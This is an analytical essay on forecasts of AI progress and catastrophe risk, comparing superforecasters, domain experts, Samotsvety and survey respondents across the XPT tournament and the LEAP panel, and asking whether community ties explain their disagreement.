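Such methods also need a starting probability, and nobody has one for extinction by AI. If the two groups' evidence were completely independent, their combined forecast would be 54% with a starting probability of 0.01%, and 0.1% with a starting probability of 10%. Neither result is a serious estimate, because the groups had read much of the same material and argued about it for months.

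Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on those risks to take part. Both groups may therefore be missing some of their most extreme members.

He recommends using the forecasts to test decisions. For example, a programme that cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth would save an expected 3 million lives on the superforecasters' figure and 24 million on the experts', counting only the eight billion people alive today. If it cost $10 billion, that would be about $3,300 or $420 per life, and a government willing to pay $1 million per life should fund it whichever group it trusts. If it cost $10 trillion, the price would be $3.3 million or $420,000 per life, and the government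 should fund it only if it trusts the experts' figure.

Alexander suggests a compromise for people whose own estimate differs from both published medians. They can generally act on the outside consensus but report their own estimate when asked. If everyone moved their estimate towards the medians before reporting it, the next survey would count the same opinions twice.

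## Do the two groups still disagree in 2026?

In LEAP, a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025, AI experts and superforecasters give almost the same answers about when AGI will arrive and how much AI will change society. But LEAP and the XPT recruited experts very differently, so the similar forecasts don't prove that anybody changed their mind. It is also unclear whether the groups now agree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which was their main disagreement in 2022.

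### Who is on the panel

The XPT's experts volunteered by answering an advertisement or a forwarded invitation. For LEAP, the institute listed the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI and wrote to them. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| Field | Experts | Main sources of names |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 76 | The most-cited authors on AI, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences |
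| AI industry | 76 | Contributors to leading AI models, and employees of well-funded AI companies |
| Economics | 68 | The most-cited authors on technology and growth, and a standing panel of prominent US economists |
| Policy | 119 | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions |

More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also admitted people recommended by those it had invited, if they met a minimum standard such as 1,000 academic citations.

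About 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists (7%) completed a survey. They differed from the full lists in two ways that could matter. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on the lists, under a broad definition that includes anyone whose employer has received funding from the movement. Employees of top AI labs made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of the lists.

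Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. If the weights corrected only for ties to effective altruism, each expert with such ties would count as half a person (14 ÷ 28) and each of the others as about 1.2 people (86 ÷ 72). The actual weights also account for age, gender, education, continent, experience, field and employment at a top lab. The weighting hardly changed the results. The median effect on a forecast was zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations.

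Weighting can only correct for things the institute recorded. If experts who think AI is overhyped are less willing to answer a survey about it than other experts of the same age, field and employer, LEAP's figures will still be too high. They will be too low if the experts who expect the fastest progress are too busy working on AI to take part.

The superforecasters were much easier to recruit. The institute invited 67 from a list kept by Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, and 60 took part. LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public.

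### A survey instead of a debate

XPT participants typically spent dozens of hours forecasting and arguing in teams. LEAP panelists get five or six questions about once a month and answer them on their own. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys. There are also prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules, and for the best written rationales. Nobody has to persuade an opponent, so LEAP can't show how either group responds to the other's arguments. But it can track the same people for several years, which the XPT did not do.

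The institute publishes the results, and panellists can compare their forecasts with other people's, so a superforecaster answering in 2026 could already have known what the experts said in 2025.

### Mostly the same forecasts of progress

The first three waves included 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. The forecasts of superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on 26% and more on 4%.

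Murphy and colleagues also compared individuals. In a randomly chosen pair of one expert and one superforecaster, the expert is 9.8 percentage points more likely than the superforecaster to be the one who expects faster progress. Leaving aside ties, the expert expects faster progress in about 55 of every 100 pairs, and the superforecaster in about 45.

Forecasts that are "statistically indistinguishable" may still differ, because a survey with only 60 superforecasters could easily miss a modest difference. Some differences were large. The median expert expected self-driving vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters were more optimistic about medicine, expecting drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of the sales revenue from recently approved US drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

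The experts' field made little difference to their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of fields on every forecast and found 32 significant differences in 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. LEAP shows no clear sign that economists doubt AI progress or that industry employees exaggerate it, though both groups have a reputation for doing so.

### AGI by about 2050

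LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is human performance in 2025.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

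This definition sets a high standard for mental work but doesn't require any physical work, such as fixing a pipe.

Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked for the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the three-year difference between the groups is small compared with the experts' uncertainty.

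The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will recognise AGI at some point this century, which they consider 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, by 2050, and 0.8 × 75%, or 60%, by 2065. The chance reaches 50% between those years, around 2057. These figures are rough because they treat the medians as one person's forecast.

Like the XPT's question about Nick Bostrom, this one is settled by human judgment, in this case the panel's own. The institute plans to run LEAP for at least three years, so the panel may no longer exist in 2050. A footnote to the institute's post also describes the question differently, as being about the first year in which a commercial system beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. That is a higher standard than beating someone at the 90th percentile.

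### How much AI will matter by 2040

The eighth wave also repeated a question from the first wave that used the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, invented this scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. It is roughly logarithmic, so each step up represents a much larger impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The only example for level 10 is the rise of humans.

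Panellists divided 100% among the levels AI might reach by 2040. These are the averages for the top three levels in 2026:

| Level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (century) | 35% | 34% |
| 9 (millennium) | 24% | 23% |
| 10 (epoch) | 11% | 8.5% |
| Any of these | 70% | 65.5% |

The question is especially useful because 264 experts and superforecasters answered it twice, about nine months apart. Each person's expected level is the sum of the levels, each multiplied by the probability that person gave it. Among those who answered twice, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

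The level that superforecasters most often considered likeliest rose from a technology of the decade in the first wave to a technology of the century in the eighth. About three-quarters of the participants, however, stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

Some superforecasters may have moved closer to the experts because they had seen the experts' forecasts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' forecasts ended up slightly above the experts' original ones, and the experts' forecasts rose too. Both groups were probably also reacting to developments in AI between the two sets of forecasts.

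### Whether the risk gap has closed

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035.

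Superforecasters are thus no longer the less worried group on every question about harm from AI. But the threshold for this question is low enough that an airliner crash caused by a faulty AI system could meet it. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. A catastrophe in the XPT would have to kill more than 800 million people, at least 16 million times this question's threshold. A forecaster could put the chance of the smaller event at 70% and still consider the larger one almost impossible.

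LEAP also included a question about catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold. Respondents gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the LEAP experts' medians with those from the XPT.

| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | XPT superforecasters | XPT AI experts |
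|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.13% | 12% |

For 2100, the LEAP experts' forecast under slow progress is almost the same as the XPT superforecasters', and their forecast under rapid progress is close to the XPT experts'. So the speed of progress over the next few years changes the median LEAP expert's forecast by about as much as the two XPT groups differed in 2022.

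The institute describes the increase from slow to rapid progress as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The panellists' main explanation was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed, as the XPT's teams had, about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

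In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the total risk if progress was slow.

The institute's summary of the wave gives the experts' median forecasts for catastrophe but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't show whether the gap between their risk estimates has closed. The groups' agreement on other questions can't show this either, because in 2022 they came much closer to agreeing about whether AGI would arrive this century than about how dangerous it would be.

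The two groups also differ in their views on AI's overall effects. In the eighth wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts. About half of the superforecasters and 68% of the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These answers are consistent with superforecasters still giving catastrophe a lower probability, but they are very indirect evidence of it.

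The groups do agree about some responses to AI and some of its benefits. Both saw an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a first release because Anthropic had already released them.

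The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a tenth wave, which followed in June and July. Experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller. If they think about risk in the same way, rapid progress would raise their catastrophe forecasts by less than the experts', but the disease forecasts don't show whether they do.

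### The 23% that was not a probability

Combining the two catastrophe forecasts into one overall risk requires knowing how likely the experts think rapid progress is. The first LEAP paper appeared to provide this, reporting that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the actual state of AI. The answers were therefore predicted vote shares, not probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 20% for "rapid" because she expected that share of panellists to interpret the descriptions differently and choose it.

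A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the survey, compared this to an election. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, his chance of winning might be 80% or 90%, not 55%. The reader had also objected that each scenario was a detailed bundle of achievements, so the one that matched reality best might still match it badly. For example, AI could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the others without having developed the new cancer cures which that scenario described.

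The pseudonymous blogger titotal took up the criticism, discussed it with the institute and published a full explanation of the error. The institute corrected the post on 25 November 2025 and also revised the paper. In both, it now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The correction weakens one of the paper's main claims. Murphy and colleagues had used the 23% as evidence that most experts rejected the short timelines of AI company leaders, but a predicted vote share cannot show this. The experts may well reject those timelines, as their later AGI forecasts suggest. The error does not affect the AGI and Richter-scale results, because those questions asked for probabilities.

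Good Judgment, the company that supplies LEAP's superforecasters, has complained about another summary. The fifth wave asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting ability. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects to calling their answers "bullish" and argues that the full report was much more cautious than the institute's blog post. Good Judgment's reputation depends on human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter.

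### Changed minds or different experts?

The evidence suggests that the gap narrowed both because superforecasters came to expect more from AI and because LEAP's experts expect less from it than the XPT's experts did.

The best evidence that superforecasters changed their minds comes from the Richter-scale question, because the same people answered it twice. But their answers were only nine months apart, and the two groups already agreed on most questions when LEAP began in 2025. Most of the narrowing between the groups therefore happened before LEAP, or came from surveying different experts.

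The closest comparison for the period since 2022 is between the Bostrom question and LEAP's question about AGI. The LEAP figures here are half of each group's 80%.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022: Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| LEAP, 2026: most panellists agree that AGI exists | 40% by 2047 | 40% by 2050 |

The superforecasters' probability has about doubled, while the experts' has fallen slightly. It would be odd for the same experts to become less confident over four years in which AI advanced faster than they had forecast. One possible explanation for the fall is that LEAP's definition is stricter than Bostrom's own judgment would be. If so, the definition would also have lowered the superforecasters' answers, and their views would have changed even more than the table suggests. The other possible explanation is that LEAP's experts were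 more cautious to begin with.

Their forecasts of economic growth offer a little evidence of that. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave a 15% chance of world growth above 15% in some year by 2070. LEAP's median expert, even when told to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, gave only a 10% chance that advanced economies would grow by 10% or more in 2050. The questions differ, since growth could take off in a year other than 2050, but the later forecast does not seem like one from people who expect explosive growth.

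LEAP's economists and policy specialists probably don't explain its experts' caution, because they answered much as the computer scientists did. How each project recruited its experts is a more likely explanation. The XPT attracted people willing to spend months on existential risk, while LEAP asked prominent specialists for less than an hour a month.

Because of these differences, LEAP's 2050 and 2047 are not directly comparable with the XPT's 2046 and 2060, which were dates for a system that could, among other things, learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The direction of the gap is safer to compare. Superforecasters gave the later date or lower probability on every XPT question about timelines, but now their date is slightly earlier than the experts'. The size of the gap is less comparable because it varied so much with the wording in 2022.

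Comparing the XPT's superforecasters with LEAP's is reasonable where the questions match, because both groups have the same kind of forecasting record. The catastrophe question is the best one to compare because both use the same threshold, although LEAP's forecasts depend on the speed of progress and the XPT's did not. Comparing the two sets of experts can show how prominent specialists in 2026 differ from the volunteers of 2022, but not whether any expert changed their mind. The institute would have to ask the original participants the same questions again to find that out.

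## Does the gap come from the communities the forecasters belonged to?

About 42% of the XPT's experts reported having attended an effective altruism (EA) meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers give both figures in the tournament's full report and acknowledge that they drew heavily on the EA community for their experts. The people each group knew and trusted may therefore partly explain why the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters.

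The way the organisers recruited explains much of the difference in attendance. Besides universities and companies, they contacted organisations that work on existential risk. A notice on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, invited people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk (*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*). The organisers recruited 32 AI specialists, 15 people who studied long-run risks in general, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and nine in climate. Only 14% of the prominent AI specialists the institute later listed for LEAP had EA ties, even under a broader definition.

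Attending a meetup is a crude measure of belonging to a community. It includes someone who went once out of curiosity but excludes someone who has worked for years at an EA-funded organisation and never attended one. The 42% also covers experts from all fields, so the share among AI specialists may differ.

The experts had also spent more time on the subject. In the previous year, 44% of them had worked more than 200 hours (about four hours a week) on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The people who worked those hours may be largely the same people who went to meetups. If so, comparing attendees with non-attendees would also mean comparing people who had studied the risks with people who had not.

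Attendance alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because a large majority of attendees would have to give high estimates. Suppose that experts who had never been to a meetup gave the same range of answers as the superforecasters, and that 15% of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% or more. Half of the AI experts gave at least 3%. If 58% of the experts were non-attendees, they would supply about 9 of those 50 percentage points (0.58 × 15%), and the attendees, who make up the other 42%, would have to supply the remaining 41. That would require 98% of attendees to give at least 3%. If 30% of superforecasters gave at least 3%, the figure for attendees would be 78%. Both the 15% and the 30% are guesses.

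### Selection, influence and knowledge

One reason a community might give higher estimates is selection, meaning that people who already fear AI choose to work on it. A student who finds the arguments convincing may become an AI safety researcher, while an equally clever student who finds them unconvincing may become an accountant. If so, the experts were already worried when they entered the field, and studying it further did not make them much more worried. We would then expect equally well-informed people who chose other careers to be less worried.

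Some of this selection may be for personality. In the 2023 follow-up study, the sceptics spent more time on each question than the concerned participants and were more likely to finish tasks on time. Some early reviewers of the study guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. Openness could lead someone both to attend an EA meetup and to give a high estimate, even if the meetup had no effect on the estimate. As a test, one commenter on the XPT proposed inviting university teachers and doctoral students in unrelated subjects to a similar tournament. They would have as little spare time as the experts but would not have chosen existential risk as a career.

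Social influence affects people after they join a community. Members adopt estimates they hear repeatedly from people they respect, or find that they lose friends or work if they disagree. Their estimates should then cluster around those of prominent members, and move when those members change their minds. Karger described a possible example to Rodriguez and Harris. In some of the tournament's discussions, an expert would base a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. These exchanges continued without resolution.

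If knowledge explains the gap, people should become more worried as they learn how AI works and how hard it may be to control, whatever community they belong to. AI specialists should then be more worried than nuclear or climate specialists from the same community, and people without EA ties should become more worried when they study AI.

Peter McCluskey, the participant who noticed little machine learning expertise in the tournament, gives a small example of knowledge changing someone's mind. He debated someone who found it very mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical treatment of causation, they began to think the problem might be solvable. A reader of McCluskey's account objected that Pearl's methods mostly calculate effects from a causal structure that somebody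 has already supplied, and that nobody had a satisfactory way to learn that structure from raw data.

All three processes could be at work at once, and none of them would make the experts wrong. People who think a bridge is unsafe may be more likely to become bridge inspectors, but the bridge may still be unsafe. Selection and influence do, however, make agreement within a group weaker evidence that the group is right. If the errors of any two of n forecasters have a correlation of ρ, averaging all n forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the 29 AI experts count as 4.4 independent forecasters and the 88 superforecasters as 4.8, so having three times as many superforecasters makes little difference.

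### The superforecasters' own community

The same three processes could have lowered the superforecasters' estimates. The Good Judgment Project picked them for their accuracy on questions that mostly resolved within a year. The status quo usually lasts that long, so people inclined to expect continuity have an advantage on such questions. The project may have selected some superforecasters partly for that inclination, which would also make them doubt that AI will transform or end the world.

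They also form what Hadshar calls "a relatively small social group", and Karger recruited partly on a forum where they decide what to work on next. Their answers about timelines converged during the XPT, which could mean that they were conforming or that they were learning from the same evidence.

Both groups also had something to lose by changing their minds. One commenter on the 2023 study argued that AI safety researchers have a strong motive to believe in the danger, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. The commenter thought superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. But a superforecaster's reputation depends partly on not falling for hype, and McCluskey recalls that many of them suspected recent AI progress was hype of the kind that had led to earlier disappointments. This motive is probably weaker than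 an AI safety researcher's, since few superforecasters have built a career on AI being harmless.

### Comparisons within the tournament

The gap existed before the two groups met. In the first stage, when participants forecast privately, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%, a factor of 12. Pressure from teammates during the tournament therefore did not create the gap. By the end the factor was eight, because the experts had halved their estimate, even though they spent the whole second stage among other experts, who might have been expected to make one another more worried. Karger does not put much weight on the fall, which may partly reflect news about AI safety at the time. The private forecasts also don't rule out that people had influenced one another in the years before the tournament.

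Comparing AI specialists with the other experts is a better test of the effect of knowledge, because both groups came from the same recruitment drive. The postmortem survey's medians for AI specialists and for all experts allow a rough comparison. The median of a whole group lies between the medians of its parts, so if the median for all experts is higher than the AI specialists' median, the other experts' median must be at least as high as the median for all experts.

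| Survey question | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Experts in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | at least 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | at least 16% |

On both questions, the median forecast of the experts who did not specialise in AI was at least as high as that of the AI specialists. If knowledge of AI were the main reason for the experts' higher forecasts, the specialists should have given higher forecasts than the experts in biology and nuclear policy. Something all the experts shared, such as a community or a general interest in existential risk, would better explain the results.

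Caution is needed here because the people who studied long-run risks in general may have known a good deal about AI, and the others may have borrowed the specialists' opinions. One biology expert recalled going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions, having little to add. Participants answered the survey alone, but by then they had been reading each other's forecasts for months.

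The survey comparison concerns how soon powerful AI will arrive, but the groups disagreed more about how dangerous it would be, and the evidence on that is less direct. Experts from all fields put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at only 0.55%, and experts put the chance from natural causes near zero. Much of the 6% therefore probably came from AI or engineered pathogens, even though most of the experts did not specialise in AI.

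The forecasts of nuclear war count against the idea that experts had just absorbed EA's best-known numbers. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10%, a hundred times his 0.1% for nuclear war. In the XPT, the AI specialists' estimate of extinction from AI was only 5.5 times the nuclear specialists' estimate of extinction from nuclear war. The nuclear specialists' estimate was well above Ord's, even though his also covers disasters that people survive. It also exceeded the superforecasters' estimate by almost the same factor as the AI specialists' estimate did for AI. The nuclear specialists could have given higher estimates than the superforecasters without any influence from EA, because people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to study it.

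Karger also compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried. The two groups' median forecasts on the short-range questions hardly differed. Experts who expected faster growth in the cost of training AI also did not seem much more or less worried than the other experts. So the worried participants did not get their high estimates from a different view of the next few years. They might still have known more about something those questions did not cover, such as how hard it is to give an AI system safe goals.

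### Good forecasters with EA ties

Samotsvety's members have strong forecasting records, and the group has close ties to EA, so its forecasts help compare communities while holding skill roughly constant. It publishes its AI forecasts on the EA Forum, and the FTX Foundation, then a large EA funder, asked it for some of them. Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Samotsvety (2023) updated the group's AGI forecasts.

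| Forecast | XPT superforecasters | Samotsvety |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 31% |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 63% |
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 81% |
| AI catastrophe (XPT) or takeover (Samotsvety) by 2100 | 2.13% | 25% |

The two groups gave similar probabilities that AGI would arrive this century, but Samotsvety thought it would probably come much sooner and be far more dangerous. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability of AGI gives about 31% for Samotsvety and 3% for the superforecasters. This is only a rough measure of how dangerous each group thought AGI would be, because an AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, and people could use an AI they still controlled to kill that many.

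The questions about AGI also differed. The XPT asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Samotsvety used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try in good faith to identify the AI and human contestants try to prove they are human. In *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) explain that an AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human contestants. They told forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its exact wording. An AI might pass such a test years before it convinced Bostrom.

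The AGI forecasts also date from January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, whereas the XPT closed in October 2022. But this timing can't explain the difference in risk estimates, because Samotsvety published its 25% estimate in September 2022, while the tournament was still running.

Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters differ in more than community. Readers who compared them guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer thinking about AI and had more technical expertise. Only 13 of them took part in the risk forecast, and they had chosen to work together. Their AGI forecasts were similar, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points for 2030 and 11 for 2050. One of the more cautious members gave 44% for 2050, still more than twice the XPT superforecasters' median. The members may have agreed because they influenced each other, or because they already thought alike when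 they joined.

Samotsvety's high estimate of AI risk therefore shows that a strong forecasting record does not by itself lead to a low one. It is weaker evidence about which feature of the group led to that estimate.

### Two groups with the same argument

Open Philanthropy paid for a comparison that removes some of these differences. It asked 21 superforecasters, through Good Judgment, to review the report by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the foundation, and to estimate the probability of each premise in his argument. Their combined forecasts implied about a 1% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, compared with Carlsmith's original 5%.

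Samotsvety discussed the same argument. One member had expected a lot of scepticism, but it reports that almost all of its forecasters gave at least a 5% chance to power-seeking AI disempowering humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Carlsmith counts disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate steps, but he thought the first would almost certainly lead to the second, so the distinction makes little difference.

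Here the two groups had the same argument, the same deadline and strong forecasting records, but their estimates still differed by a factor of five or more. Carlsmith defines each step in detail, so they could no longer have been talking about different kinds of AI disaster. This is good evidence that something about the groups other than their forecasting skill and knowledge of the argument affected their estimates. The obvious candidates are their communities, their technical knowledge and the kind of person who joins each group.

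The reviews also test whether superforecasters give low numbers only because they have never studied the case for concern. These 21 had studied it closely and still arrived at 1%. But that is almost three times the 0.38% from the XPT, even though it covers 30 fewer years. Part of the increase comes from the definition, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. Part may have come from spending time on the argument, as the knowledge explanation predicts, or from breaking it into steps, which can raise estimates even if forecasters learn nothing.

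### Researchers outside the movement

If the experts' worry came mainly from EA, machine-learning researchers outside the movement should be much less worried. The AI Impacts surveys offer the largest sample of such researchers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers 2,778 AI researchers, who answered almost the same questions as respondents had in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts finds people through their publications instead of advertising for those who care about existential risk, and Karger contrasts this with the XPT's convenience sample.

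EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* reports that the median researcher gave about a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from AI, though individual answers ranged from almost zero to near-certainty. That median is above the XPT experts' 3% and 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, which looks like strong support for the experts.

But the researchers answered a question more likely to produce a high estimate. AI Impacts told them to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and asked about its long-run effects, with human extinction as an example of an extremely bad one. The closest XPT figures come from the postmortem survey, which asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3%, and the AI experts at 7%. The researchers' 5% is halfway between. They would probably have given a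 lower figure for extinction alone, so on a matching question they might have been closer to the superforecasters than to the experts.

Non-response makes the result even harder to interpret. Only about 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied. If half of the respondents gave at least 5%, and researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, then only a third of all those contacted hold it. If they were five times as likely to reply, the share is a sixth. The lowest possible share, if every worried researcher replied, is half of 17%, or 8.5%. The typical machine-learning researcher may therefore be much less worried than the typical respondent, though a sizeable minority must be worried.

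Researchers who build AI systems also form a community shaped by selection and incentives. People who think AI is likely to be catastrophic may avoid building it, and those who do build it have an incentive to believe their work is safe. Both effects would lower the researchers' risk estimates, so even a perfect survey of them would not show what people would conclude from technical knowledge alone.

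Giving less weight to experts with EA ties hardly changed LEAP's results, so community seems to have little effect on forecasts of AI progress. However, the same weights also corrected for other things, and the effects of these corrections could have cancelled out. Most of the forecasts were also about progress rather than catastrophe.

The general public's median forecast for extinction from AI was 2% when the question asked for a percentage, five times the superforecasters' figure. Most of these people presumably had neither EA ties nor expertise in AI, so people can arrive at a forecast of 2% or 3% without either. But their answers were far lower when the question included examples of rare events, so they may have meant little more than "unlikely" by 2%.

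### The concerned camp of 2023

The 2023 adversarial collaboration compared communities almost by design. Staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the wider EA community recommended the 11 concerned participants. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts from the XPT, so expertise did not always lead to worry. The organisers also chose participants for their high or low estimates, so the starting gap between the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% can't show where those estimates came from.

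Each side thought the other lacked knowledge. McCluskey could not get sceptical superforecasters to look closely enough at recent AI progress to see why he disagreed with them. Another participant in both projects complained that most of the AI-concerned people in the XPT understood machine learning only superficially and had not dealt with serious critiques of their arguments. If both were right, few of the people arguing knew much about machine learning, so differences in that knowledge would explain little of the disagreement.

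Both camps expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that people's social and intellectual groups can be important predictors of their beliefs about AI risk. Learning from peers need not be conformity, because a colleague whose judgment has proved good may have noticed something important if she becomes less worried. But if each camp's members mainly update on one another's views, the camps can remain far apart for years even when everyone is reasonable.

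One reader of the study wondered whether LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI that overlaps with EA, had taught its users to trust long arguments too much. People in academic philosophy constantly meet arguments that convince almost nobody but their authors, which teaches them caution. LessWrong users have come to agree on several big questions, which might make them more optimistic about argument. The reader added that these users may agree only because they have similar personalities.

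### How much does community explain?

The groups' estimates are for different outcomes and dates, but arranging them by EA ties and forecasting record makes a pattern visible.

| Group | EA ties | Forecasting record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Few | Strong | 0.38% (extinction by 2100) |
| Superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith | Probably few | Strong | 1% (existential catastrophe by 2070) |
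| Samotsvety | Many | Strong | 25% (AI takeover by 2100) |
| XPT AI experts | Many | Mostly unknown | 3% (extinction by 2100) |
| AI Impacts respondents | Probably few | Mostly unknown | 5% (extremely bad outcome, no deadline) |
| The public | Probably few | Mostly unknown | 2% (extinction by 2100) |

People with strong forecasting records gave far higher estimates if they had EA ties, but EA ties made little difference among people without known records. Neither community nor forecasting skill alone explains the order of the groups' estimates.

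The strongest evidence for the view that community explains much of the gap comes from the two assessments of Carlsmith's argument, in which skilled forecasters considered the same premises and came to very different conclusions. The XPT's experts in other fields expected powerful AI at least as soon as the AI specialists did, without sharing their training, which also supports this view. Karger and colleagues also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. People whose friends and colleagues are mostly worried could easily make this mistake, though people in general tend to assume that others think as they do. On this view, both groups arrived at the tournament with beliefs they had formed among like-minded people, and a few months with strangers did little to change them.

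One argument that community explains little of the gap is that people outside EA, including the public and many machine-learning researchers, also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters. Nuclear specialists' estimates of nuclear risk exceeded the superforecasters' by about as much as AI specialists' estimates of AI risk did, even though Ord thinks the nuclear risk is far smaller. Many people may also have joined EA because an argument about AI had already convinced them, and might have given the same estimate if they had never met another member. The experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately than the superforecasters did, which suggests that they had learned something about the technology but doesn't show that they were right about extinction.

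The evidence suggests that community matters more for how dangerous people think AI will be than for how fast they expect it to improve. Community probably explains much of the difference between Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' 1% or less, since both groups had shown they could forecast well. It is less convincing as the main explanation for the gap in the XPT between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. People with few apparent ties to EA also gave estimates of a few per cent, so the superforecasters' unusually low figure needs explaining at least as much as the experts' higher one.
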